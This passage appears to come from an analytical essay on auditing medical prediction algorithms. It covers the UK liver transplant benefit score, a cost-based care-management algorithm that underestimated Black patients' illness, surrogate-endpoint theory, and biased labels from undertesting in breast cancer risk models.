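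| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients were no sicker by UKELD, or by the measures that the United States and the Eurotransplant countries use, but their median transplant score was almost twice as high. Some could score highly enough to expect an offer even though they were too well to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to expect an offer. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group.

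Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days between the groups, while predicted survival without one differs by 598 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so nearly everyone is predicted to live about 4.5 of those five years. The transplant model therefore has little influence on the ranking, and the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. They find this ironic because the developers' main argument for the new score was that it accounted for survival after the transplant.

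The five-year limit may not explain the whole gap. Given equally severe disease by UKELD, the list model predicts that a younger patient will live more than three times as long as an older one. If that prediction is right, the limit explains the younger patient's low score. But if the model overestimates how long younger patients survive, that error also lowers their priority. This is a concern because the model was fitted to data from the waiting list, which many patients left by getting a transplant. Centres generally gave livers to those in greatest need, so patients tended to drop out of the data just as their risk of death became high.

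NHS Blood and Transplant recognised this as informative censoring and used censoring weights in the original list model. But it calculated the weights from the same characteristics already in the model, so the weights could not correct for anything those characteristics missed, such as a decline after joining the list. If centres had been quicker to transplant younger patients whose health was failing, the remaining data would make younger patients seem more likely to survive without a transplant than they were. An audit could in principle detect this error, though not the effect of the five-year limit. But few patients wait more than two years, so the auditor would have little data for checking the model's predictions for years three to five.

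Younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer for a transplant than people over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. The score is a plausible cause, though waits also depend on blood group, body size and the livers that centres allocate themselves. When NHS Blood and Transplant simulated the current version of the score on past patients, 78 of the 205 people aged 17 to 39 received a liver. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, therefore seems to have overstated the effect in telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

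### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The original score also put patients with liver cancer at a disadvantage. It used separate survival models for people with and without cancer, and adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's data raised their predicted survival on the waiting list. A longer predicted life without a transplant means a lower score. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the problem in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, but NHS Blood and Transplant's monitoring committee had already noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting.

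Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant traced much of the problem to the lack of long follow-up. The models started from a baseline survival curve for a typical patient, then raised or lowered it according to other characteristics. The original curve for cancer patients came from only 660 registrations, and it shifted greatly depending on which registration year the statisticians chose as the baseline. In a results paper that accompanied the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reran a year of allocations with 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list and ranked first for 5% of livers under the original score. That 5% share ranged from 2% to 24% when the statisticians changed the baseline year and the data.

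The working group gave up on estimating the curves from the waiting list and built them from published research. For patients without cancer, the statisticians took the short-term death rate at a given severity of disease and held it constant for five years. For patients with cancer, they used the survival of patients elsewhere who had seemed suitable for a transplant but did not get one. The revised score, which came into use on 4 October 2022, rests partly on assumptions about what would have happened to British patients who stayed on the list, because too few stayed long enough to find out.

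In the simulation of the version that the group recommended, cancer patients ranked first for 15% of livers, up from 5%. By NHS Blood and Transplant's own estimate, this reduced the total life lived by everyone on the list from 4,086 to 3,886 patient-years. The group had rejected some versions that produced more patient-years because they gave cancer patients too little priority. It was thus willing to give up some measured benefit for a fairer distribution between diseases, but it did not do the same for age:

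| Age | Patients on the list | Received a liver in 2018–19 | Would receive one under the recommended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 49 | 376 | 156 (41%) | 131 (35%) |
| 50 to 59 | 409 | 183 (45%) | 169 (41%) |
| 60 or over | 394 | 213 (54%) | 252 (64%) |

NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged the shift towards older patients and attributed it to the greater priority for cancer patients, who tend to be older. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the simulation the recommended score gave livers to 39 more people aged 60 or over than had received them in practice, but to only 16 more cancer patients. Part of the difference may arise because the simulation did not account for centres sometimes declining an offer for the patient at the top of the list.

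### The case for the score

On its website, NHS Blood and Transplant gives two aims for the scheme, fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life from each liver. A five-year score suits the first aim much better than the second. Someone likely to die within months cannot wait for another liver, while a patient with years to live may get a later offer. The toy example leaves out the possibility of a later offer because it assumes that the younger patient either gets this liver or never gets one.

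Allen and colleagues report that waiting-list mortality fell after the scheme began. Attia, Webb and colleagues also accept that short-term mortality fell, and add that death rates on the list became equal across age groups. An auditor who measured fairness by equal waiting-list mortality would conclude that the scheme had made allocation fairer by age, although livers moved from younger patients to older ones over the same period.

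The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to the ninety-month review, so at least one year was no better than before. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this time. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that the score was introduced together with national sharing of livers, which could have saved lives by itself. Every simulated version of the score led to fewer deaths and removals than the 61 that occurred in 2018–19, but the simulations also assumed a single national list.

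Other researchers defended the score in *The Lancet* in 2023. According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Giving them lower priority could therefore be medically sensible, but this would not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record lengthens their predicted survival without treatment. The same comment cites Qu and Schmelzle, who pointed out that MELD, the severity score used in many other countries, has its own problems with cancer patients, so returning to a simpler formula would not guarantee them fair treatment.

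Replacing five years with a lifetime would be difficult too. No registry can show how long a 25-year-old who receives a liver today will live, and an estimate of 30 more years depends on future treatments and on how long the new liver lasts. Five years is not an unusually short limit either, since *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* tests its own method for ranking liver patients over three. Younger patients would not necessarily come first under a longer one. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had a transplant with people who did not, and found these average gains:

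| Age at transplant | Years lived without a transplant | Years lived with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 7.64 | 12.57 | 4.93 |
| 30 to 49 | 5.81 | 12.24 | 6.43 |
| 50 to 69 | 4.81 | 11.11 | 6.30 |
| 70 or over | 2.82 | 6.49 | 3.67 |

The youngest adults gained more than people over 70 but less than everyone in between. These figures also exclude survival beyond a fixed horizon, so they still understate how much young people gain. That is why people in their twenties appear to live less than 13 years after a transplant. But the figures suggest that extending the limit from five years to ten or fifteen would change the ranking by age considerably without simply reversing it.

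### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began reviewing the scheme after five years of use. Clinicians agree the allocation rules in a committee called the Liver Advisory Group, but according to the British Liver Trust, the review's recommendations go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers, who make the final decision.

In April 2025, the seven patient groups asked the reviewers to give more weight to years gained beyond the fifth, now that more data exist, and to reconsider the role of age. The draft recommendations followed in September. *NLOS* is a response to them from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. Judging by this response, the draft went further than lengthening the horizon. It proposed a score based on need, which would combine UKELD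 with other clinical factors and quality of life, and said that age should not enter it as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their scores. PSC Support welcomed all this but noted that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. It wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until a new system had proved fair, because some of its patients had depended on this.

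If the two patients in the example differed only in age and the present score left age out, its model might predict that each would live 3.25 of the next five years without a transplant. Both would then have a score of 1.25 and an equal claim to the liver. But the prediction would be 0.75 years too low for the younger patient and 0.75 years too high for the older one, so an auditor using five-year survival would find fault with this score and pass the present one, which ranks the younger patient last. The error would matter to older patients, because more of them might die waiting if the score no longer accounted for their higher risk.

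In his *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Derek Manas of NHS Blood and Transplant announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe belonged to the working group behind the 2022 revision and co-wrote the *Lancet* letter and the 2024 study of age. Manas gave no start date for a new scheme and did not say whether the five-year limit would remain in the meantime.

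## Health spending as a stand-in for health need

The liver score uses five-year survival in place of lifetime survival. In another widely studied case, an algorithm predicted how much patients' care would cost, and health systems treated the result as a measure of how ill they would be. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

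*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools at a large academic hospital. The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward for its programme everyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, or about 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year).

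Health spending is known within months of the year's end, but the outcome that matters is need for care, which no database records.

### Equal spending, unequal illness

The algorithm looks fair when judged by spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with spending, which the software was built to predict, would have approved it.

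Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Both results can be true because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but patients may still lack transport or time off work, distrust doctors or face discrimination. Black patients also had more spending on emergency visits and dialysis and less on surgery and specialists. Over the whole sample, they had 58% more active conditions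 than white patients but cost only 12% more. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast for an improved algorithm, because the swaps were based on the illnesses patients actually had that year, which no model could use in advance.

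A more realistic comparison comes from three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way on different outcomes. Avoidable spending here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Outcome used for training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
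|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own outcome, and none does badly on the others. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first model to the third. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one outcome to another. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how health data represent patients, argues that spending would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable measure.

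Care-management programmes are partly meant to save money, so one defence of the original choice is that spending is close to the real target. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, but they point out that these programmes don't reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden declines that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. That is a reason to predict avoidable spending or illness instead. Ideally, a health system would predict how much each patient would gain from the programme. Illness is a substitute for that gain, which health systems assume is largest for the sickest patients.

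Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%.

### When one outcome can replace another

Let S be the substitute outcome and Y the final one, both either present or absent, and keep R for the score and G for the group. Suppose an auditor has found that the groups match on S at every score:

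P(S = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(S = 1 | R = r, G = b)

Whether they also match on Y depends on how Y follows from S. Some people have Y after having S, and others have Y without it, so the final risk in group g at score r is

P(Y = 1 | r, g) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1, r, g) × P(S = 1 | r, g) + P(Y = 1 | S = 0, r, g) × P(S = 0 | r, g)

Now suppose that once S is known, Y depends on neither group nor score. The chance of Y is then some fixed number q₁ for everyone with S and another fixed number q₀ for everyone without it, and the formula becomes

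P(Y = 1 | r, g) = q₀ + (q₁ − q₀) × P(S = 1 | r, g)

Only P(S = 1 | r, g) on the right could differ between the groups, and the auditor has found that it is equal. Calibration therefore carries over from S to Y, although the auditor has to convert each risk of S into a risk of Y. If Y also depended on the score, but in the same way in both groups, the conversion would be more complicated, but the groups would still match.

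The argument fails if S leads to Y more often in one group than in the other. Take everyone with a particular score, and suppose that 30% of them have S in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have S | 30% | 30% |
| Have Y, among those with S | 60% | 80% |
| Have Y, among those without S | 10% | 20% |
| Have Y overall | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% |

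The score looks fair on S, but the same score means a 25% final risk in A and a 38% final risk in B. If a health system helps everyone at or above this score, people in A get help once their final risk reaches 25%, while people in B with a 35% risk do not. Better predictions of S would not fix this, because they are already right.

A fair score can also look unfair when it is checked against S. People in B would have the same 25% final risk as those in A only if 8.3% of them had S (0.083 × 80% + 0.917 × 20% = 25%). A score that gave both sets of people the same value would be correct about Y, but an auditor checking it against S would find rates of 30% in A and 8% in B, and would report that it greatly overestimates risk in B.

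### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before anyone audited algorithms, because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict rule for using an earlier measurement instead. A surrogate is acceptable if a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate is also a valid test for a difference on the final outcome. To make this checkable, he required that the rate of the final outcome at any time should not depend on the treatment x once the surrogate's history S(t) is known:

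λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

The surrogate must also carry some information about the final outcome. If group replaces treatment, Prentice's equation becomes the condition on q₁ and q₀ above. Prentice allowed for this kind of replacement by extending the rule to other exposures and characteristics in studies without randomised treatment.

Under this rule, a surrogate is valid only for a particular comparison. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a valid surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one in a trial of cholesterol drugs, because they prevent heart disease in a different way. He also considered using deaths in the first two years of a trial in place of all deaths, which works if death rates after year two are the same under every treatment. For the liver score, which would be used to compare ages instead of treatments, the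 same condition would require 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds to die at the same rate after year five.

For the same reason, a surrogate can be valid for a whole population and fail for one group within it. Suppose group A in the example makes up 90% of patients and group B 10%. Among all patients with S, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% have Y, and among all those without S, 11% do. Now suppose a drug cuts the share of people with S from 30% to 20% in both groups and affects Y in no other way. In a large randomised trial, 62% of patients with S and 11% of those without it would have Y in both arms, because each arm contains the same mixture of A and B. S therefore passes Prentice's test. But an auditor who used the trial's figures to convert a 30% risk of S into a risk of Y would get 26.3% for everyone, which is close to the true risk for A (25%) and far too low for B (38%).

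Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often any surrogate would meet his rule. He cited a large American trial in which a programme improved blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full effect, and may never undo the earlier damage. A similar problem can arise between groups, because two people with the same blood pressure today may have had very different blood pressure over the past twenty years.

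### Substitutes that cause the outcome or result from it

Some substitute measures come before the final outcome and help cause it, while others result from it. Health spending results from illness, just as an arrest results from an offence, but an early missed payment comes before a loan default. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) show in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that this order determines what an auditor can conclude.

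If the substitute S is a cause of Y, they count it as unbiased when people with the same S have the same chance of Y in every group, which is Prentice's condition again. If S is a consequence of Y, the test runs the other way: people with the same Y must have the same chance of S in every group. Spending fails this second test, because equally ill Black and white patients cost different amounts. The criteria also assume that the information in the model affects the later of the two outcomes only through the earlier one. The table gives the conclusions for people with equal scores:

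| Substitute | Groups match on the substitute | Groups differ on the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased cause | They match on the final outcome | They differ on the final outcome, with further assumptions |
| Unbiased consequence | They match on the final outcome, with further assumptions | They differ on the final outcome |
| Biased cause or consequence | They differ on the final outcome, with further assumptions | No conclusion |

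An unbiased cause is therefore best for showing that a model is fair, while an unbiased consequence is best for showing that it is unfair. Using unbiased substitutes requires further assumptions, mainly about how closely the substitute is linked to the final outcome. Suppose doctors record some complication in 60% of people who have the final outcome and in 10% of those who don't, in both groups. A 20-point gap between the groups in the final outcome then produces a gap of only 0.5 × 20 = 10 points in the complication. With a weaker link or a small sample, the auditor could easily miss it.

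For a biased substitute, we must also assume that two differences don't happen to cancel. If Y occurred in 39% of people with S and 19% of people without it in group B, instead of 80% and 20%, the final risk would be 25% in both groups, although S would still be biased. Such coincidences are unlikely to hold at every score. Good results on a biased substitute are therefore normally evidence that the model is unfair on the outcome that matters, which is the most uncomfortable entry in the table.

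Mhasawade and colleagues tested spending as a stand-in for health need, using synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential originals. They first trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its score, white patients cost more than Black patients, so by the standard of spending the model overestimated Black patients' risk. Letting the model use race, the usual remedy, made spending at that percentile equal, which an auditor who saw only spending would have recorded as an improvement. But it also widened the gap in chronic conditions. The likely reason is that the model learned that Black patients cost less than white patients with similar records, and lowered their scores.

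Applying the criteria requires knowledge from outside the data. An auditor can recognise a biased substitute only by comparing it with at least one unbiased substitute, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open what to do when there is none. In their reanalysis, they assumed that the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased substitute.

### Newer evidence on label bias

In November 2026, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the same synthetic records in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* to locate the errors more precisely. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted patient-years into five sets, each containing similar medical records. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36. But predictions averaged 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest set, which held a third of the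 patient-years, and were too high in the other four.

Overall, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. Part of this gap arose because the score was too low for both races in the sickest set, which contained 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of white ones. Raising every prediction in that set equally would remove this part but would not change the gap within the set, where the score underestimated conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients.

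Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model on spending and another on chronic conditions. The spending model overestimated women's number of conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which would happen if women's care cost more than that of men with the same number of conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions had no detectable gap between the sexes and a small one between Black and white patients (0.13 conditions). The commercial score had only a slight gap between women and men, so the larger gap may depend on how the researchers built their spending model. Still, an auditor who checked spending models only for racial gaps would have missed the gap between the sexes.

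A biased outcome can also exaggerate a disparity, rather than conceal it as spending did. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline tumours on breast scans, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. They scored its outlines from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). The model scored 0.73 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.77 for the oldest group when measured against outlines drawn by expert radiologists, a gap of 0.040. The gap was 40% larger, at 0.056, when the model was measured against outlines drawn by another program, which were less accurate for young patients.

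When the researchers trained a model on the program's outlines and compared its outlines with the experts', the gap grew to 0.066, 66% larger than the original 0.040. They tested whether each gap was statistically significant but not whether the gaps differed from one another, so the percentages are less certain than they look. A larger gap is to be expected, because a model trained on poor outlines for young patients learns to draw poor outlines for them.

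When a model performs worse for one group, a common response is to collect more data on that group, but correct outcome data may matter more. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, either by removing members of a disadvantaged group or by changing some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. Removing people harmed fairness less than researchers usually assume. Changing outcomes did more harm, especially when other information in the data revealed group membership. The researchers tested the models on unaltered outcomes, but these aren't necessarily correct. For example, in COMPAS, one of the seven datasets, arrests stand in for offences.

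### Working with imperfect substitutes

Few substitutes would pass Prentice's rule, but without them auditors often couldn't do an audit at all. Chronic conditions are known within the year, while the disability and early death that care management is meant to prevent may be decades away. Patients whom the software passed over would go without help while auditors waited for those outcomes.

Switching to a different but still imperfect substitute for health need quickly reduced the disparity in this case. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced spending with an index that combined predicted spending and predicted health, and left the rest of the method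 unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some reduction was to be expected, because the index was built partly to predict the health measure they used to judge it. But the change didn't require new patient data or a special fairness technique.

Auditors can also compare several substitutes. Spending and chronic conditions led to opposite verdicts on the same scores, which strongly suggests that at least one of them is biased. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical algorithms before use, treats a change of verdict as a reason to look for a better measure of need, but not as an automatic reason to stop deployment. It requires a measure that is not derived from the training outcome or the information behind it, that comes from outside the model's input data, and that a clinician can defend as tracking need.

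Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, present a method for comparing outcomes before building a full model. It estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. They tested it on 1,024 patient records, half from each race. The estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 among patients at high risk of high total spending, but did not differ significantly among those at high risk by chronic conditions. Using 3% of the data, the method therefore favored the same outcome as Obermeyer and colleagues. However, it measures whether the selected patients resemble each other, so an outcome could pass the test without measuring need.

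Another test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* requires a model to predict every acceptable substitute better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. In a university admissions example, a model passed the test for gender, but the result for race was inconclusive. The test guards against a model that mostly detects race, but the care-management software had a different fault. A model could pass by predicting spending far better than it predicts race and still underestimate Black patients' illness.

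Agreement between substitutes is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients in the hospital's data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). On a strict reading of the conditions in *RISED*, a count of diagnoses is a doubtful measure of need, because access to care affects both the count and spending. Physical measurements depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they can be biased too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen less accurately for some racial groups because of differences in skin.

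A biased substitute can still support a conclusion if the auditor knows the direction of the bias. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 diagnosed conditions and white patients had 3.8. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, who see doctors less often, the true gap is larger. For there to be no true gap, doctors would have to have missed about a fifth of white patients' conditions, even if they had found every condition in Black patients. That is hard to believe, because the blood pressure readings and blood tests also show that Black patients are sicker at the same score.

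## Cancers that are recorded only if someone is tested

Like the chronic conditions in the spending study, a cancer enters a patient's records only after someone finds it. A breast tumour can grow for years without symptoms, and until a mammogram or biopsy reveals it, the patient's records look like a healthy woman's. The results of any audit that compares predicted cancers with recorded ones therefore depend partly on how often each group gets tested.

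Software can now estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, a set of X-rays that screening programmes take every year or two. The best-known model is Mirai, which Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* and trained on 210,819 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital. Mirai combines the four standard images, two of each breast, to estimate the risk of cancer for each of the next five years. It can also use information such as age and family history. If a hospital does not supply this information, Mirai estimates it from the images and predicts risk about as well.

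American doctors have begun to use such scores. In 2025, the Food and Drug Administration authorised its first tool for predicting five-year risk from a routine mammogram, Clairity Breast (AJMC, 2026). The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres, added image-based scores to its screening guidelines in spring 2026. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* reports that the guidelines advise women from age 35 with a five-year risk above 1.7% to consider an MRI scan in addition to a yearly mammogram. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools Comparative Tables* gives the cut-off as 1.7% or more. Doctors already recommended MRI to women with a lifetime risk of at least 20%, which on average corresponds to a five-year risk of about 3.2%, so the new cut-off includes many more women.

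As with statins, a small error in one group's estimated risks can put its members on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### Women who do not return for screening

A woman counts as a positive case as soon as a cancer appears in her hospital or registry records, and as a negative case after five years without one. Researchers differ in how they treat women who stop attending before the five years are up.

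Because Mirai estimates risk year by year, it can be trained on women with short follow-up. But when Yala and colleagues tested how well it identified high-risk women, they kept only examinations followed by either a cancer within five years or five years of negative follow-up. They also excluded cancers diagnosed within six months, which the mammogram itself may have revealed. In the Boston test data, all 441 examinations with a later cancer remained, but the number without one fell from 25,267 to 8,843, so the share followed by cancer rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Counting women with short follow-up as cancer-free gives the lower figure and excluding them gives the higher one, so the true five-year rate is probably in between. *DL Risk Scores Flag Interval Cancers in Breast Screening*, a British test of Mirai, similarly excluded mammograms with less than 40 months of follow-up.

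Researchers can also use a cancer registry to find later diagnoses. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) studied women who had mammograms in British Columbia between 2013 and 2019, and searched the province's registry for cancers up to June 2023. Women who stopped attending stayed in the data, and the registry would show any cancer later diagnosed in the province. But a woman appears cancer-free in the registry if her cancer is undiscovered or was diagnosed after she moved to another province.

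A large study of Mirai by Leslie Lamb and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, used mammograms from 2009 to 2018. AJMC's *Rethinking Supplemental Screening* (2026) reports that follow-up ran to December 2023 to ensure a complete five-year record of cancers. However, a woman who changed hospitals in the second year of follow-up may have had her cancer diagnosed elsewhere.

### Equal risk, unequal detection

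Suppose that in each of two groups of 10,000 women, 200 (2%) develop breast cancer within five years. In group A, 2,000 women stop attending screening, compared with 6,000 in group B. Screening finds every cancer among the women who keep attending. Among those who stop, half of the cancers cause symptoms and are recorded in the registry within five years, and the other half are found later. The registry therefore records 90% of group A's cancers within five years but only 70% of group B's.

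| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among women who keep attending | 160 | 80 |
| Cancers among women who stop, recorded in time | 20 | 60 |
| Cancers among women who stop, recorded too late | 20 | 60 |
| Rate if everyone without a recorded cancer counts as cancer-free | 180/10,000 = 1.8% | 140/10,000 = 1.4% |
| Rate without the women who stopped and have no recorded cancer | 180/8,020 = 2.2% | 140/4,060 = 3.4% |

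An accurate model predicts an average risk of 2% in both groups. If the auditor counts everyone without a recorded cancer as cancer-free, the model seems to overestimate risk by 11% in A and by 43% in B. If the auditor instead leaves out women who stopped attending and have no recorded cancer, the error reverses, as in the earlier two-group example, and the model seems to underestimate risk by 11% in A and by 42% in B.

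An auditor who trusted the registry might correct the apparent overestimate by multiplying A's scores by 0.9 and B's by 0.7. A woman with a true risk of 2.2% would then be advised to consider an MRI if she were in group A, where she would score 1.98%, but not if she were in group B, where she would score 1.54%. Women in B would need a true risk above 2.43% to pass the cut-off, compared with 1.89% in A. Because fewer women in B would be scanned, doctors would find even fewer of their cancers in time, and the next audit would seem to justify lowering B's scores again.

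The 2% figure is a simplification because some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. A higher recorded rate is therefore not always closer to the rate of harmful cancers.

### When missing tests distort a model

The same problem affects many hospital models. Developers often use laboratory results to identify conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and they count untested patients as not having the condition. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied what happens when doctors test one group less than another.

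Disparate censorship means that groups have different testing rates, which may be reasonable if one group is healthier. Undertesting means that people at the same risk are less likely to be tested in one group than in the other. Overall testing rates can be equal despite undertesting, for example if the undertested group is at higher risk.

Let t = 1 if a patient gets a test and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the true condition. If the test is always right, the recorded condition is Y′ = t × Y. Suppose also that the decision to test depends only on a patient's risk r and group g. Then

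P(Y′ = 1 | r, g) = r × P(t = 1 | r, g)

A model trained on records therefore estimates the risk of the condition multiplied by the chance of a test. If the chance of a test is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, the model estimates a true risk of 2% as 1.8% in the first group and 1.4% in the second, as in the registry example.

Chang and colleagues asked when this would make a model rank patients better in one group than in the other. They used the AUC, which is the share of correctly ranked pairs when the outcome is yes or no, and a matching version of xCI for pairs drawn from different groups. The answer depends on how the groups differ:

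- If both groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same relation between characteristics and disease, undertesting creates no gap. The model cannot tell the groups apart.
- If one group simply has more high-risk patients, undertesting the lower-risk group need not create a gap, but undertesting the higher-risk group can.
- If the same characteristics imply different risks in the two groups, a gap can appear when doctors' testing decisions do not follow each group's actual risk. Doctors might, for example, look for the heart attack symptoms typical of men and overlook those more common in women.

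Chang and colleagues tested these conclusions on simulated patients with ten characteristics each. A patient had the condition if a score based on those characteristics reached 5. Doctors tested everyone above a threshold score and a small random share of the rest. Raising one group's threshold from 5 to as much as 7 left more of its cases unrecorded. They trained one model on the true conditions and another on the recorded ones, then compared both models' predictions with the true conditions.

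When doctors undertested the higher-risk group, the gaps in ranking grew with the threshold. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the AUC gap never exceeded 0.01, and the gap for pairs across groups stayed between 0.04 and 0.06, close to the result with true conditions. The higher-risk group has most of the cases, so undertesting it removes much more of the information the model needs to learn from. When the relation between characteristics and disease differed between the groups, the gaps grew as that difference or the undertesting increased. Counting untested patients as negative did no harm when they really were negative.

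Even if a model still ranks patients correctly, its scores may be too low for a fixed cut-off. If women in groups A and B have similar mammograms, a model trained on both groups' registry records would rank women equally well in both groups. However, it would learn an average risk of 1.6% for everyone, which is below the 1.7% cut-off, when the true average is 2%. An auditor who used the same records would also report that the model underestimates risk in A and overestimates it in B, although it treats them identically. The theory and the simulations also assume that a patient's characteristics completely determine whether they have the condition, which is far from true of mammograms and future cancer.

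Unequal testing occurs in practice. Chang and colleagues examined 337,630 admissions of white patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital. Black patients were significantly less likely to get each of seven common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, while rates for two others did not differ significantly. These differences do not prove undertesting, because the comparison did not match patients by risk.

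They suggest first estimating whether doctors require a higher risk before testing one group. Developers could then reweight the data, as with censoring weights and under similar assumptions, or use methods that treat untested patients as unknown instead of negative. They say that detecting undertesting remains an open problem when the same characteristics imply different risks in different groups. Testing people at the same risk equally often would address the cause and find the missed disease.

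### Accuracy by race and ethnicity

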